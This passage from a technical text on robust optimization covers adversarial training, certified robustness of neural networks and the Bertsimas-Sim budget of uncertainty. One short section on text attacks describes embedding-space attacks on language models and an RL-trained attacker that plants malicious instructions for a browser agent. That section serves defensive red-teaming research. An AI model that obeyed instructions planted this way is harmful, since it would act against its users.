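If we add a second dog, C, at $(0.8, 0.7)$ to cat A and dog B from the two-pixel example, A lies halfway between B and C, so no linear classifier can label all three correctly. With $w = (2,-1)$ and $b = 0$, the scores of A, B and C are 0.25, −0.4 and 0.9, and their hinge losses of 0.75, 0.6 and 1.9 add up to 3.25. An attacker who can move the three pictures by a combined 0.1 in the maximum norm raises this by $0.1 \times 3$ to 3.55. If the attacker could move each picture by 0.1, the total loss would be 4.15.

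Xu and colleagues call it overly conservative to limit the disturbance to each example separately, because the resulting penalty grows with the number of examples. The criticism is fair if the disturbance is noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction. Adversarial training uses the per-example limit anyway, because an attacker can alter every picture.

When a classifier classifies every example correctly, the formula can overestimate the damage from an attack. A cat with a score of 1.2 has no loss, and an attack that lowers the score by 0.3 creates a loss of only 0.1. The penalty is then an upper bound on the damage, so the classifier is at least as robust as the formula implies.

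The argument also covers some nonlinear classifiers. Kernel methods map each input to a long list of features and apply a linear classifier to them. Xu and colleagues show that for common kernels, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the features. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, for example, a Euclidean change of 0.1 in the input moves the features by just under 0.1. A classifier that withstands small changes in the features therefore also withstands small changes in the input. This works because the designer fixes the features in advance. A neural network learns its features, and nothing in ordinary training stops them from magnifying small changes.

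### From formulas to searches

Two groups applied the min-max objective to neural networks in 2015. Ruitong Huang and co-workers trained networks against what they called a strong adversary, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, described adversarial training as robust optimization of the network's parameters. Both replaced the loss near each picture with a linear approximation. The dual-norm formula gives the worst perturbation for this approximation, which changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, is exact for the two-pixel classifier but can be far from the worst case for a network.

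Shaham's group tested its networks only against the one-step attack and reported 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could be that accurate against every attack at ε = 0.7.

Mądry's group used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the norm ball, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has left the ball, and repeats. The table shows the accuracy of three large networks on CIFAR-10 for a ball of radius 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

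| Training pictures | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Attacked in one step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row was more accurate on images altered by the one-step attack than on unaltered ones. It had learned to recognize the narrow range of perturbations that this attack produces, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

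To test whether PGD also misses the worst case, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per picture. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. Later results roughly support this. In one comparison from 2023, a smaller network trained by PGD kept 46.7 percent accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack and 43.6 percent against a stronger attack.

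They also acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Random starts are weak evidence against these, because in many dimensions a region can be wide along every coordinate and still fill very little of the volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a box that spans 99 percent of the norm ball's width along each of them fills only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the ball's volume.

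### A ceiling and a floor

Robust optimization and adversarial training both approximate worst cases that they cannot compute, but they err in opposite directions. If $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation that a search finds and $U$ is a bound proved by duality, then

$$L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;U(\theta,x,y).$$

An approximate robust counterpart uses an upper bound $U$ on the worst case, so any plan it accepts is safe. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the perturbation its attack finds, which is only a lower bound, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low.

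The earlier quadratic constraint, with a true maximum of 8 and a proved bound of 9, illustrates both mistakes. If the limit is 8.5, duality rejects a safe plan because its bound is 9. A gradient search that starts with all three errors at zero has no slope to follow, so it stays there and reports 0, which would lead it to accept an unsafe plan if the limit is 7. A random start would fix this example, but searching from more starting points would still not prove that a plan is safe.

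Training can also lower the loss that the search finds by making the search fail, as happened with the network trained on one-step attacks.

Some defences caused the same failure by design. Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds every brightness to the nearest 0.05 before computing its score. The score is then flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack on cat A makes no progress. But the old attack, which moves the picture to $(0.4, 0.85)$, still produces a score of −0.05 and the wrong label. An attacker can find this picture by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Athalye and co-workers used such approximations in their 2018 attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, list among the defences that failed several ways of preprocessing images and thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness with a row of on–off values.

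### Does the outer step still go downhill?

Even with a perfect attack, training still needs a way to update the parameters. The usual method computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image and takes a step against it. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth in the parameters and only one perturbation maximizes it. Mądry's group claimed that the step lowers the worst-case loss even when several perturbations tie for the maximum, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample.

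A gradient step computed at one worst-case perturbation can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations give losses of $1 + 2\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $1 - \theta_1 + \theta_2$. At $\theta = (0,0)$ both losses are 1. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient moves $\theta$ to $(-0.2, -0.1)$, which lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second, and so the worst case, to 1.1. A smaller step also raises the worst-case loss. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would have reduced both losses.

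In a convex problem such a setback is temporary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the graph of the worst-case loss and never rises above it. Methods that follow subgradients with suitably shrinking steps still reach the minimum. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019), Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues proved that their training method converges to a saddle point when the loss is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation, but noted that deep networks do not meet these conditions.

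Near ties are probably common, even if exact ties may be rare, because the experiment with 100,000 starts found many distant perturbations with nearly equal losses. The remedy is to combine the gradients of several bad perturbations. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the set of worst perturbations can be infinite, so Latorre's group approximates the best direction from a finite number of them. Their method improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals between layers, and the group said current theory could not explain why.

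### Training for too long

The uncertainty set in a planning problem describes the situations the plan will face. A classifier, however, will face new pictures, which are almost never within ε of a training picture. So even solving the problem exactly on the training set would not guarantee robustness on new pictures.

In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new pictures usually keeps improving as training continues. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, accuracy on new pictures under attack can get worse instead, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on new pictures under a PGD attack fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while the loss on the training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent.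 Stopping PGD training at its best point kept the CIFAR-10 error rate at 43.2 percent, as good as the 43.4 percent reported for TRADES, a newer method. Stopping early in this way matched nearly all the apparent progress made since Mądry's paper.

Training on one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this from robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline.

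*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is much milder at a radius of 2/255 than at the usual 8/255. Researchers have attributed robust overfitting to noisy labels, memorized examples and sharp minima in the loss, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations based on the stability of training and how complex a robust classifier has to be. None of these explanations is settled. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

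### An attacker with the wrong goal

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is an upper bound on the error count when suitably scaled, so lowering it is a sound goal for the defender. But raising an upper bound need not raise the error count, so maximizing cross-entropy may be the wrong goal for the attacker.

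Suppose there are ten labels and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the right label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximizes it picks the first. The classifier still answers correctly, although the second perturbation would have caused an error. With only two labels this cannot happen, because the perturbation with the highest loss gives the right label its lowest probability, and the classifier errs whenever that probability is below one half.

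Robey's group gives the attacker a different objective, the margin

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big(f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for label $j$. A positive value means that the classifier errs. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the best result, while the defender goes on minimizing cross-entropy. The two no longer play a zero-sum game, because one side's loss is not the other's gain.

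In their CIFAR-10 tests, the accuracy of a network trained by ordinary PGD fell from 45.9 percent at its best to 39.5 percent at the end of training, under a 40-step PGD attack. With the new method it fell only from 45.2 to 45.0. They conclude that the wrong attacker objective causes robust overfitting, a claim that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats. The evidence doesn't establish this, because under APGD, an attack that tunes its own step size, ordinary training lost only 1.7 points, and the two methods were almost equal at their best, at 44.4 and 44.3 percent. The tests also covered only one small data set and one modest network.

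Using the margin also leaves the larger problem unsolved. Robey and colleagues prove that no adversarial example exists if the margin's true maximum is not positive, but a gradient search on a deep network may not find that maximum. In their own table, the final PGD-trained network kept 42.6 percent accuracy under APGD but only 39.5 percent under a simpler 40-step attack. Each figure is only an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack.

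### Small networks that can be made convex

Some neural networks can still be trained by solving a convex problem. In 2020 Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed that training a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, with the usual penalty on its weights, is equivalent to a convex problem if the network has enough units. Each unit is either on or off for a given training picture, and once its on-off pattern across the training pictures is fixed, its output is linear in its weights. The convex problem includes a linear model for every possible pattern and constraints that keep each model consistent with its pattern.

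Yatong Bai and co-workers extended this to adversarial training. They require each unit to stay on or stay off throughout the norm ball around every training picture, which is an ordinary robust linear constraint. For example, a unit with weights $(-1, 1)$ receives 0.25 from cat A. A perturbation of at most 0.1 per pixel changes this by at most 0.2, so the unit stays on. If no unit can switch, the network is linear within each ball, and the dual-norm formula gives the worst case exactly. The requirement excludes some good networks, so the method is conservative, like other approximate robust counterparts.

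The difficulty is the number of patterns, which is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a thousand pictures of only ten pixels each. Bai's group therefore uses a random sample, which makes small problems practical but does not help with the deep networks in everyday use.

### Searching through text

The inner problem is even harder for language models, because the attacker changes text. Someone who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ choices. Improving an attack by swapping one token at a time works, but it is too slow to do at every training step.

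In 2024 Sophie Xhonneux and co-workers attacked the embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so the search can take gradient steps in a norm ball, as with pictures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. But the ball only approximates the set of texts an attacker could write. Most points in it correspond to no text that anyone could type, while a complete rewording of a request may lie far outside it. In 2025 Csaba Dékány and co-workers combined the two approaches by applying small changes to the embeddings of text that was already adversarial, and found that this protected models better than earlier methods.

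Developers also use language models as attackers. In December 2025 OpenAI described using reinforcement learning to train one to plant malicious instructions for its browser agent to read, then training the agent on the attacks that worked. An attacker that learns can find worse cases than a fixed list of prompts contains, but these still give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A stronger search may raise that bound, as happened with the defences that Nasr and co-workers broke.

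## Can convex duality prove that a neural network is robust?

To certify a prediction against every perturbation, including those that a search such as PGD would miss, one has to show that the correct label stays ahead of every other label throughout the norm ball. With $f_j$ again the network's score for label $j$, the number to find is the lowest lead of the correct label $y$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{j\ne y}\;\big(f_y(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\big).$$

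If the smallest classification margin over the perturbation ball is positive, no perturbation in the ball changes the network's answer, so a proven positive lower bound on that margin is enough to certify robustness.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

A network of ReLU units is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. One could therefore solve a linear program for each on–off pattern, but $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units.

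Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". Let each variable be a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can then compute

$$\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-x_2-(1-x_3)\big),$$

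which is zero if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. To rule out values between 0 and 1, two more units compute $\max(x,0)-\max(2x-1,0)$ for each pixel, which is zero only at 0 and 1. (The test for this in the paper's appendix also accepts 0.5, so this version uses a different one.) Let the correct label's lead be the sum of all these terms. Starting from a uniform mid-grey picture with ε = 0.5, an attacker can bring the lead down to zero exactly when some choice satisfies every clause.

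This is a worst-case result, and some real networks can be verified. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. But their method could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of a single input to a network of this size.

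### Replacing each unit with a triangle

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, gave up the exact answer and looked for a lower bound. Suppose a unit's input $a$ is known to lie between $\ell$ and $u$ for every perturbation in the ball. If both limits have the same sign, the unit never switches and is already linear. If not, they replace the equation $h=\max(a,0)$ for its output with three inequalities:

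$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge a,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(a-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 2, the last inequality is $h\le 2(a+1)/3$. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the inequalities allow any value from 0 to 2/3. The allowed points form a triangle with corners at $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, which is the smallest convex set that contains the unit's graph over this range.

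Once every unit is constrained to its triangle, minimizing the lead is a linear program. The constraints allow everything the network can actually do, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum. A positive minimum therefore proves that the prediction is safe, but a negative one is inconclusive.

Take a network with two hidden units and a picture of a cat, with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. If the attacker changes the two pixels by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, let the units receive

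$$a_1=0.5+7.5\delta_1+7.5\delta_2,\qquad a_2=0.5+7.5\delta_1-7.5\delta_2,$$

and let the cat's lead over the dog be $2.8-h_1-h_2$. Both inputs range from −1 to 2. The lead is 1.8 on the unaltered picture, and its lowest value in the ball is 0.3, which the attacker reaches with $\delta_1=0.1$. The picture is safe. In the relaxed problem, however, the attacker can choose $\delta=(0.1,0)$, which gives both units an input of 1.25, and then claim an output of 1.5 from each. The lead falls to −0.2, so the relaxation proves nothing. It would certify this picture up to a radius of about 0.091, while the network is really safe up to 0.12.

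Relaxing a single unit would not have loosened the bound. The lead is linear, so its minimum over one triangle lies at a corner, and the original unit can reach all three corners. The looseness comes from combining units that the relaxation treats separately.

### A backward pass instead of a solver

Solving a linear program for every picture and every wrong label is too slow for training. Wong and Kolter therefore used weak duality, which guarantees that any valid multipliers prove a bound, as in the factory problem. They showed that a single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients, produces valid multipliers for the relaxed network.

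The pass starts at the lead and works towards the pixels. Where a unit's output lowers the lead, the pass replaces it with the triangle's upper edge. In the example, this gives

$$2.8-h_1-h_2\;\ge\;2.8-\tfrac23(a_1+1)-\tfrac23(a_2+1)\;=\;0.8-10\,\delta_1\;\ge\;0.8-0.1\times10\;=\;-0.2.$$

This is the linear program's value, without a solver. The last step is the dual-norm formula for a linear function over a norm ball.

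Where a unit's output raises the lead, the pass uses a lower line $h\ge\alpha a$ instead. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the choice affects only how tight the bound is. For example, suppose a unit's input ranges from −1 to 2 and its output is added to the lead. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 0 on the unit's contribution, which is exact, while a slope of 2/3 gives a lower bound of only −2/3. Wong and Kolter always used the slope of the upper edge, here 2/3, because it makes the whole pass linear.

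They find the limits $\ell$ and $u$ by applying the same bound to each hidden unit, one layer at a time. Cruder limits, computed as if each unit in a layer could vary independently within its own range, can make the result useless. In one random network with four hidden layers, an output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, but its crude limits were −11.68 and 13.47.

The bound is a function of the weights with a computable gradient, so it can replace the attack in training. The outer step then lowers a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss an attack finds. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the resulting network misclassified 1.80 percent of unaltered test digits and 4.11 percent under PGD. The proof limited the error under any attack in the ball to 5.82 percent, so the true worst-case error lies between 4.11 and 5.82 percent. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 1.07 percent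 of unaltered digits and 81.68 percent under PGD, and the bound gave no guarantee for it. Training on the bound took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

The bound also works on new pictures whose true label is unknown. If it certifies that no change within ε alters the network's prediction, the picture cannot be one that the network labelled correctly before a change within ε caused a mistake. The check flags every picture altered in this way, but it also flags some harmless ones.

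Much of the method repeats the derivation of a robust counterpart, with the norm ball as the uncertainty set. Wong and Kolter first have to enlarge the set of possible network outputs, which was not needed in the factory problem, so their counterpart is approximate. They also add something new by computing the multipliers with a formula that has the structure of a network. The training problem remains non-convex in the weights, so gradient descent may miss the best network, but the certificates are valid for whatever network it finds.

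### Semidefinite and Lagrangian certificates

Two other groups published certificates at about the same time. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and trained the network and its certificate together. They proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could cause more than 35 percent error on MNIST. Wong and Kolter's bound of 5.82 percent came from a larger convolutional network. On the small networks that both methods could handle, Wong and Kolter's method had lower proven error but higher ordinary error.

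Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, then extended the idea to ReLU networks of any depth, including networks not trained for it. The starting point is that $h=\max(a,0)$ is equivalent to $h\ge0$, $h\ge a$ and $h(h-a)=0$. The last equation contains products, and products can link one unit to another. In the cat example, let $p=7.5\delta_1$ and $q=7.5\delta_2$, both between −0.75 and 0.75, and let $S=h_1+h_2$ and $D=h_1-h_2$. Adding the two units' equations gives

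$$S^2+D^2=(1+2p)\,S+2qD.$$

Since $2qD\le q^2+D^2$, we have $S^2\le 2.5\,S+0.5625$, so $S$ is at most 2.71. The lead is then at least 0.09, which proves the picture safe where the triangles could not. A semidefinite program searches for the best argument of this kind. It treats each product of two variables as a new variable and requires the matrix of products to be positive semidefinite. The number of entries in that matrix grows with the square of the number of units, so the method takes a lot of computation for large networks.

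Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, skipped the relaxation and attached multipliers directly to the network's own equations. With a multiplier of 2/3 for each unit, the sum of the outputs in the example splits into

$$h_1+h_2=\big(h_1-\tfrac23a_1\big)+\big(h_2-\tfrac23a_2\big)+\tfrac23\,(a_1+a_2).$$

Each part is now easy to maximize on its own. The first two are at most 2/3 each, reached at either end of the unit's range, and the third is at most 5/3, so the total is at most 3 and the lead is at least −0.2. Their method covers many kinds of units besides ReLU, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound. But the best multipliers give the same result as the triangles, though the argument doesn't use them. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) recounts that Dvijotham's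 group had proved that their dual for ReLU networks matches the dual of a convex relaxation.

### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, for most common kinds of units, relaxing each unit separately as tightly as possible gives the same bound as the Lagrangian dual of the original problem. Faster or better ways of choosing multipliers can approach that bound but not improve on it.

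They then measured how much the limit matters by solving the relaxed problems exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines. The table gives upper and lower bounds on the error under attack for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver ran for at most an hour, and where it did not finish, its result is a range.

| How the network was trained | ε | Error under PGD | Exact solver | Best per-unit relaxation | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
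|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD training | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Training on Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the PGD-trained network, even the best per-unit bound overstates the true error by at least 27 percentage points, and solving the relaxation exactly lowers the fast bound by only about 10 points. The relaxation is nearly tight for the network trained on the bound, because training adjusted its weights to make it so. Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images from each data set. For ordinary and PGD-trained networks on MNIST, the radius they could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. Part of that gap may exist because PGD can miss smaller attacks.

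The limit applies only to methods that relax each unit as a function of its summed input, so it doesn't cover semidefinite relaxations or bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but it gets past the limit by treating the unit as a function of all its separate inputs. In the cat example, this closes the gap completely. When the first pixel is at its highest, neither unit can receive less than 0.5, so both must be on and the relaxation can't overestimate their outputs there.

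### Splitting the problem into cases

Another way past the limit is to divide the ball into cases in which some units cannot switch, and to bound each case separately. Methods of this kind are known as branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex is one of them. In the cat example, three cases are enough:

| Case | Bound on $h_1+h_2$ | Lead at least |
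|---|---|---|
| First unit off | 2 | 0.8 |
| First unit on, second off | 2 | 0.8 |
| Both on | $a_1+a_2\le2.5$ | 0.3 |

The lowest of the three is the exact answer. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case time is still exponential. Good bounds reduce the number of splits by settling cases early.

The fast backward pass leaves out the condition that defines each case, so older tools passed the cases to a linear programming solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds the condition to the pass with one more multiplier, $\beta\ge0$. Where the first unit is off, $a_1\le0$, so adding $\beta a_1$ never raises the lead. The minimum of the lead plus $\beta a_1$ over the whole ball is therefore a lower bound on the lead in this case. In the example, the bound is 0.8 with β = 0 and 1.13 with β = 2/3, against a true value of 1.3. Gradient steps on a graphics processor can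 tune thousands of these multipliers at once. Wang and colleagues report that the method is up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

The α,β-CROWN verifier combines this method with tuned values of the slopes α that Wong and Kolter had fixed. It won the annual competition for such tools in 2021 and again in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Seven tools completed the evaluation, on 25 sets of problems that included these:

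| Problem | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional networks | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, so most units cannot switch on or off. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, because attention multiplies variables together and is harder to bound. They were tested at a radius of 1/255, with 100 seconds for each picture. Their benchmark leaves out pictures that PGD could attack or that simple bounds could certify. Scores on the rest help rank the tools, but they are not the share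 of all pictures that a tool can certify. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the competition's next edition for July 2026.

That share is the certified accuracy, the usual measure for networks trained to be provably robust. An image counts only if the network labels it correctly and a verifier proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the label. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 94.18 percent and an accuracy of 95.89 percent under PGD. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in using a seven-layer convolutional network. Its radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, and it uses α,β-CROWN to verify the trained networks.

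The bounds used during training are often much looser. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) studies interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit and ignores all dependencies between units. In the cat example, it allows both outputs to be 2 at once and gives a worst-case lead of −1.2, far worse than the triangles give. In 2018 Sven Gowal and co-workers trained networks on these bounds and, after careful tuning, reached the best certified accuracy of the time, although Wong and Kolter had dismissed such bounds as useless for robust classification. Training can adapt a network to a loose bound until the bound is accurate for that network, as Salman's last row shows for the triangles.

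On TinyImageNet, the guarantee covers changes of 1/255 to each pixel, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

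## What does robustness cost, and can the cost be tuned?

A plan that must work for every possible value of the data usually does worse than the best plan for the expected values. This difference is called the price of robustness, and it is highest in Soyster's box model, where every coefficient may take its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) let the planner choose any level of protection from none to Soyster's.

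### Counting the coefficients that go wrong

Take one constraint, $\sum_j a_jx_j\le b$, and suppose that each coefficient $a_j$ can differ from its nominal value $\bar a_j$ by up to $\hat a_j$. An error in that coefficient can add at most $c_j=\hat a_j|x_j|$ to the left side. The planner picks a budget Γ, the number of coefficients that may go wrong by their full amount at the same time. For a whole number Γ, the constraint must leave room for the Γ largest contributions:

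$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\beta(x,\Gamma)\le b,\qquad \beta(x,\Gamma)=\max_{|S|=\Gamma}\;\sum_{j\in S}c_j.$$

If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient may deviate by the remaining fraction of its maximum. With contributions of 5, 3 and 2, the protection function β is 0 for Γ = 0, 5 for Γ = 1, 6.5 for Γ = 1.5 (5 plus half of 3), 8 for Γ = 2 and 10 for Γ = 3, which is Soyster's case.

There are more than $10^{38}$ ways to pick 34 coefficients out of 200, so nobody can write one constraint for each. But β is also the optimum of a small linear program, in which an opponent spreads Γ units over the coefficients with at most one unit on each. Its dual has a price $z$ for each unit of budget and a surcharge $p_j$ for each coefficient. Putting the dual into the constraint, as with the factory's multipliers, gives

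$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\Gamma z+\sum_j p_j\le b,\qquad z+p_j\ge\hat a_jy_j,\qquad -y_j\le x_j\le y_j,\qquad z,p_j,y_j\ge0.$$

In the example with Γ = 1.5, the optimal value of $z$ is 3, and only the largest contribution needs a nonzero $p_j$, with $p_1=2$. The total is $1.5\times3+2=6.5$.

The method is entirely linear, so it also suits problems with yes-or-no decisions, which are harder to combine with the curved constraints of ellipsoidal sets. If only the costs of such decisions are uncertain, the optimal $z$ is either zero or one of the possible cost increases. Fixing $z$ leaves an ordinary problem with altered costs, so finding a robust shortest route through a network of 1,000 roads takes at most 1,001 ordinary route searches.

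### What the budget guarantees

The constraint is certain to hold if no more than Γ coefficients are wrong. It will probably hold even if more are wrong, because independent errors tend to cancel. Let the errors add $\sum_j c_j\xi_j$ in total, where the $\xi_j$ are independent and each has a symmetric distribution between −1 and 1. The average of $e^{t\xi_j}$ is then at most $e^{t^2/2}$, and Markov's inequality gives, for any $t>0$,

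$$\Pr\Big(\sum_j c_j\xi_j\ge\Omega\|c\|_2\Big)\;\le\; e^{-t\,\Omega\|c\|_2}\prod_j e^{t^2c_j^2/2}\;=\;e^{\,t^2\|c\|_2^2/2\,-\,t\,\Omega\|c\|_2}.$$

Choosing $t=\Omega/\|c\|_2$ makes the right side $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$. Requiring the constraint to hold with a margin of $\Omega\|c\|_2$ gives the robust counterpart for an ellipsoid of size $\Omega$, so a solution to that counterpart violates the constraint with probability at most $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$. Bertsimas and Sim use the same method to show that a budget $\Gamma$ over $n$ uncertain coefficients limits the probability of a violation to $\exp(-\Gamma^2/(2n))$.

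They also prove a sharper bound. It is exact in some cases where all contributions are equal and each error takes its full size, with up and down equally likely. The table gives the budget that keeps the probability of a violation below 1 percent.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n)$ | Γ from the sharper bound | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
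| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

Protecting against 33.9 errors is enough with 200 coefficients, but with five the planner has to protect against all five, because so few errors can easily go the same way.

### What protection cost in three problems

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on the problem of choosing the most valuable cargo from 200 items without exceeding a weight capacity of 4,000. The items had nominal weights between 20 and 29, each uncertain by 10 percent. The best unprotected load was worth 5,592, and full protection reduced this by 5.5 percent. A budget of 36.8 reduced it by only 1.54 percent and kept the probability of overloading below 0.57 percent.

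Their second problem divides money among 150 stocks, where higher expected returns come with higher risk. Without protection, all the money goes into the riskiest stock, for an expected return of 20 percent, and the worst outcome in 10,000 simulations was a loss of 8.9 percent. With an uncertainty budget of 20, the expected return was 16.8 percent and the worst simulated outcome was a gain of 12.5 percent. The portfolio stays the same for budgets from about 17 to 41, and only its worst-case return under the budget falls. A single stock can lose no more than its own full error, so the safest stock's worst-case return stays at 12.7 percent. Above a budget of about 41, this is higher than the diversified portfolio's worst-case return, and all the money goes into the safest stock. The expected return then drops to 15 percent and the standard deviation nearly doubles, from 0.013 to 0.024.

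In PILOT4, the industrial problem from the NETLIB study, tuning hardly helped. No constraint had more than 29 uncertain coefficients. Full protection against errors of 2 percent worsened the objective by 7.1 percent, and accepting a 2.3 percent chance of violation reduced that loss only to 6.9 percent.

All these probabilities assume independent errors. If the cargo weights came from one scale that read 10 percent too low, every item would be heavier than recorded, and the load chosen with Γ = 36.8 would exceed the capacity by more than 200. Bertsimas and Sim handle this by counting the independent sources of error instead of the coefficients. With a single source, the guarantee requires full protection.

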